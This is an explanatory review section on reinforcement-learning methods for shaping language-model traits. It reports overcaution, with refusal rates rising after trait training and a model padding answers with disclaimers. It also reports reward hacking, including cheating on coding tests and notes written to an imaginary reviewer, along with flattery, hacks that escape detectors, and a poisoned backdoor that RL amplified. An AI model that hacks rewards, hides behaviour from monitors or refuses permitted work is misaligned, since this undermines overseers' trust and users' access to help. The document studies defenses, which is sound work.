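Developers can use the policy-gradient update to spread wanted traits by changing the reward from which the advantage is computed, the samples, the parameters that the gradient updates, or the starting model.

### Rewarding good traits directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a small amount of training on good behaviour improves a model more generally. They had a language model write realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and nine other subjects. The conversations targeted 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier.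 A good answer retracts the claim and doesn't invent another source.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data, and the other drew 5% of its data from the trait conversations. On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the model trained with trait conversations scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the other.

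The more important comparison used 53 tests developed independently of the trait data, covering deception, reward hacking, health advice and related subjects. The trait-trained model did better on 44, significantly so on 30, and did significantly worse on three. Its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

Three further runs changed what went into the 5%.

| Content of the 5% | Tests | Result compared with standard training |
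|---|---|---|
| Health conversations only | 19 outside health | Better on 17, significantly on 14; significantly worse on one |
| All subjects except health and science | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those from the full set |
| All subjects, but rewards for general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant improvement |

The last run shows that the gains came from the reward, not the conversations, because trait rewards on the same conversations significantly improved scores on seven of the 10 tests. The health-only run shows that the effect carries over to other subjects, making it a benign counterpart to emergent misalignment. For example, the score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though the 5% contained no coding tasks. A plausible reason is that the same parameters support honesty in both settings.

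Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, so the researchers looked separately at 16 tests built from real usage data. The trait-trained model was better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The benefit in real use may therefore be smaller than the overall average suggests. The paper's error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, which can differ by chance even when they start from the same model.

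Trait training also made the model harder to push into bad behaviour. An instruction to play a careless medical adviser lowered the standard model's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not become less responsive to instructions in general.

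### The December 2026 replication

OpenAI did not publish its training data or environments, so other researchers had to build their own. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 100 GRPO steps. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 51,200 rollouts over the run. They reproduced the main results. The model improved on alignment benchmarks and on trait conversations about subjects left out of training, and it became better at resisting harmful role-play instructions.

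The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models have less room for improvement.

The second explanation fits the way GRPO works. Suppose a grader gives 1 to answers that show a trait and 0 to the rest. If a model already shows the trait in 99% of its answers, 85% of groups of 16 contain only successes and produce no update. At 70%, this happens in 0.3% of groups. Newer models may therefore need harder conversations or finer grading to learn much from trait rewards. The weak results don't establish which explanation is right or how far OpenAI's result depends on its private data.

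A trait reward is also a proxy, so a model can learn to exploit it. When Anthropic rewarded honesty, Claude Mythos Preview learned to fill its answers with disclaimers. A grader that rewards expressions of uncertainty also has to penalize doubts that the evidence doesn't justify.

### Penalties for unwanted traits

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. DeepSeek-V3.2's length penalty is one example. The amount matters because the trait may be common among answers that would otherwise get a high reward.

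In the earlier example of a model that praises the user, 30% of answers were correct with praise, 20% correct without it, 10% wrong with praise and 40% wrong without it. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the covariance between reward and praise is 0.10. By the Price equation, a small step along the natural gradient would make praise more common. A penalty λ on praise reduces the covariance by λ times the variance of the trait, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Praise therefore stops spreading when

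λ = 0.10/0.24 ≈ 0.42

With this penalty, a correct answer with praise still earns 0.58, more than any wrong answer. With a penalty above 1, the same answer would earn less than a wrong answer without praise, and training could then make the model less accurate to avoid flattery.

A smaller penalty can also work, but more slowly. Once the model answers correctly nearly every time, praise is no longer a sign of a correct answer, and even a slight penalty makes praise rarer. A short training run may end before that point.

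When the penalty depends on a detector, training can favour forms of the behaviour that the detector misses, so the policy may learn to hide the behaviour rather than stop it.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can change the prompt instead of the reward. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. They want the model to learn "cheat when told to" instead of "cheat". *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning in four settings.

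In the first, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the value a visible test expected. The inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. All four prompts reduced cheating and increased correct solutions compared with training on the same data without an instruction. With two of them, the model solved more problems than before training, even though every training example cheated. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

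The other settings tested different flaws in the data:

- In restaurant reviews, every mention of ambience went with a high rating. Telling Llama 3 8B to rate such reviews higher prevented most of the loss of accuracy that the false pattern would have caused.
- In arithmetic conversations, the user was always right, which taught Gemma 2B to agree with users. Most prompts asserting that the user was correct reduced this habit, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task.
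- In replies to Reddit posts, the training examples were persuasive but abusive. Four of five inoculation prompts made the trained model less abusive than it was when developers only added a safety instruction at test time.

The exact wording of the prompt can matter a lot. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". To choose a prompt before training, Wichers and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. This strength correlated with the prompt's later success in four of five cases (coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90). The method failed for the Qwen model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, because none of the prompts made it cheat before training.

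Strong prompts may work better because the parameters change less when the prompt already makes the answer likely. With a softmax, imitating an answer that has probability p raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p. If a model cheats 2% of the time under a plain prompt, imitating a hack raises the hack's logit by 0.98 per unit of step size. If a strong prompt has already raised that probability to 90%, the logit rises by only 0.10.

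### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

That explanation doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and an instruction to cheat makes it produce more hacks, which training can then reinforce. *Recontextualisation* avoids this by sampling answers under one prompt and calculating the update as if the model had written them under another. Wichers and colleagues suggest a version of this as future work, sampling under the plain prompt and then training under the one that asks for the behaviour.

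The table compares the options for a model that hacks 2% of the time under a plain prompt and 90% when the prompt permits hacking. A hack earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0, and each prompt has its own logits. The last column gives the average rise per unit of step size.

| Method | Sampling prompt | Prompt used in the update | Rise in the hack's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Plain | Plain | 0.020 under the plain prompt |
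| Inoculation | Permits hacking | Permits hacking | 0.090 under the permissive prompt |
| Recontextualisation | Plain | Permits hacking | 0.020 under the permissive prompt |

A real model uses the same parameters under both prompts, so some of the rise in hacking under the permissive prompt carries over to the plain one. Both methods depend on keeping this carryover small. Another advantage of recontextualisation is that the model hacks in only 2% of training rollouts, and developers could lower this by sampling under a prompt that forbids hacking. The drawback is that training is no longer on-policy.

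The best evidence for inoculation in reinforcement learning comes from an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where telling the model that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced misbehaviour elsewhere. The model still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, so inoculation limited how the habit generalised but did not fix the reward.

The behaviour may also return in contexts that developers haven't tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) re-examined a finding by Tan and colleagues, who had fine-tuned models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction reduced emergent misalignment in standard tests, but GPT-4.1 models trained this way still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. A standard test with no system prompt would have missed this, so developers who use inoculation need to test the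 model under many instructions.

### Which motives the reward gets to judge

Entropy control keeps more kinds of answer in the samples, both good and bad. A prompt can favour particular kinds, and it may also affect the reasons behind an answer. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a policy explores both what to do and why. The post uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside the network that characterise the writer of a text more than the situation, and it does not claim that models feel desires.

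Different motives can produce the same answers in training, so a reward usually constrains a model's actions much more tightly than its motives. The reward can strengthen a motive only if the policy samples answers that come from that motive.

Developers can change how a model understands a hack without necessarily reducing its reward. Blocking a hack that earns reward works against the reward, so training keeps reinforcing ways around the block. The post contrasts a model that stumbles into a hack while trying to make sense of a confusing environment with one that thinks it has found an exploit. It suggests several ways to encourage the first interpretation, including prompting, filtering out unwanted rollouts, adjusting the network's activations during sampling, and giving the model a way to report hackable tasks.

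Some experiments fit the argument. Emergent misalignment largely disappears when the training prompts present the insecure code as teaching material. In another experiment, training on correct results still increased reward hacking when the reasoning behind them contained thoughts about exploits. However, as the post acknowledges, none of this evidence separates the effect of motives from that of actions. A model could also learn to describe its motives favourably while something else drives its behaviour. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, also urges caution about predicting the effects of training meant to change motives.

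### Confining what the model learns from hacks

Each of the methods so far lets an update change any trainable parameter. *Gradient routing* limits which parameters a given piece of training data can change by setting the gradient to zero for the others. *Gradient Routing*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of confining a model's knowledge of trees to a few dimensions of one layer. On words such as "tree" and "forest", training updates only the weights connected to those dimensions.

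In October 2026, Hu, Ward and colleagues, in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, applied the idea to policy-gradient training. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), works as follows:

1. Developers add a small set of new parameters, called an adapter, to the network.
2. The policy samples rollouts and receives the usual rewards, even for hacks.
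3. A monitor, such as a keyword detector or a language model, flags rollouts that seem to contain a hack.
4. Updates from flagged rollouts change only the adapter.
5. After training, the developers remove the adapter.

The monitor's verdict doesn't affect the reward, so the policy gains nothing by hiding a hack from it. This matters when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of a coding agent's rollouts contain a hack that the monitor catches, 1% contain one that it misses, and the other 89% are honest attempts with an average reward of 0.4. Both kinds of hack earn a reward of 1. Without any intervention, a missed hack has an advantage of +0.53. Discarding the flagged rollouts raises this to +0.59 because it lowers the average reward. Instead subtracting 1 from the reward of flagged rollouts raises it to +0.63.

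GRAFT leaves the missed hack's advantage at +0.53, so some of the updates from that hack still reach the main parameters. Even so, Hu and colleagues found that removing the adapter can stop hacks that the monitor can't detect. This is probably because detected and undetected hacks share much of their computation. If the adapter has learned that computation from the detected hacks, removing the adapter disables both kinds.

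The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports results for models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In the environments tested, penalties had taught the models to hack in undetected ways. With GRAFT, removing the adapter reduced or stopped the hacking, and the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks. In another experiment, which used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B learned from frontier models' rollouts that included hacks, but it did not learn to hack.

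The reinforcement-learning experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so they don't show whether the separation would hold for a frontier model with a wide range of hacks. Nothing discourages hacking while the adapter is in place, so in long runs hacks could fill most of the rollouts and leave few honest attempts to learn from. In a GRPO group with 12 successful hacks and four failed honest attempts, each honest attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. These attempts contain no hack for the monitor to flag, so their updates would reach the main parameters and make honest work less likely there.

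### Good behaviour before heavy reinforcement learning

Developers can also try to instil good behaviour before reinforcement learning begins, by selecting pre-training text, adding documents or training on supervised examples. Geodesic calls the model at this stage the *pre-RL alignment checkpoint* and argues that it deserves more study, because early habits can become entrenched. Its toy models suggest that good behaviour can last if it doesn't reduce reward, but that enough training will eventually remove it if it does.

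The habits a model starts with can strongly affect what reinforcement learning produces. Zhang (November 2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to call an outside tool controlled by an attacker. The models called the tool at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, but ordinary training raised this to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the tool gave correct answers, which earned high rewards.

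The direct evidence that good behaviour survives later training is encouraging but limited. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study in which Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents explaining the reasons for good conduct in agent tasks. This improved behaviour in new situations more than training on demonstrations alone did, and some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

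OpenAI's trait-trained model also withstood later training fairly well. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned both this model and one that had not been through reinforcement learning on bad medical advice. Both became much worse at health questions, and their HealthBench scores fell by 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. On general alignment questions, however, the trait-trained model's score fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other. The comparison included no model trained with standard rewards, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. The later training was also supervised, so the result doesn't show that good traits would survive reinforcement learning that rewards bad ones.

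Heavy reinforcement learning doesn't always change what a model responds to. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test that had found growing reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, this time on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in too many ways to say why, but the result makes it less likely that such training produces reward-seeking in every model.

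In their work on Gemini, Engels and Nanda found that filtering the supervised data was often surprisingly ineffective at removing unwanted traits. They suggest that once developers have a model with the right behaviour, perhaps through reinforcement learning, they can pass that behaviour on more easily by having the model write the fine-tuning answers for the next model. However, changing the model that wrote the answers had less effect on Gemini's expressions of negative emotion than on its confusion about dates.

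### What developers need to know in advance

The methods differ in how much developers have to know about an unwanted behaviour before they can act against it.

| Method | Knowledge of the unwanted behaviour | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Trait rewards | None, if the good traits generalise | A grader for the wanted behaviour |
| Penalties | A definition, and a detector that misses very little | A suitable size for the penalty |
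| Inoculation and recontextualisation | A description in words | A model that follows instructions |
| GRAFT | A detector that catches a good share of cases | Undetected cases that resemble the detected ones |
| Better starting model | None, if the good behaviour generalises | Training that doesn't reward the opposite |

Inoculation doesn't require developers to find the bad answers in the data, because they can add the same instruction to every prompt. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they did this with data that contained no bad behaviour, although it made the model trained on Reddit replies worse at following instructions. GRAFT requires a monitor to pick out individual rollouts but, unlike inoculation, doesn't need a description of the behaviour that the model would understand.

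Developers can rely only on trait rewards and the starting model to guard against behaviour that nobody expects, until someone notices it. For example, few people would have written an inoculation prompt or a monitor for notes to an imaginary reviewer before Claude Mythos Preview began writing such notes. Once developers know about a habit, they can return to an earlier version of the model and use the more specific methods. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures is meant to help them trace the cause.
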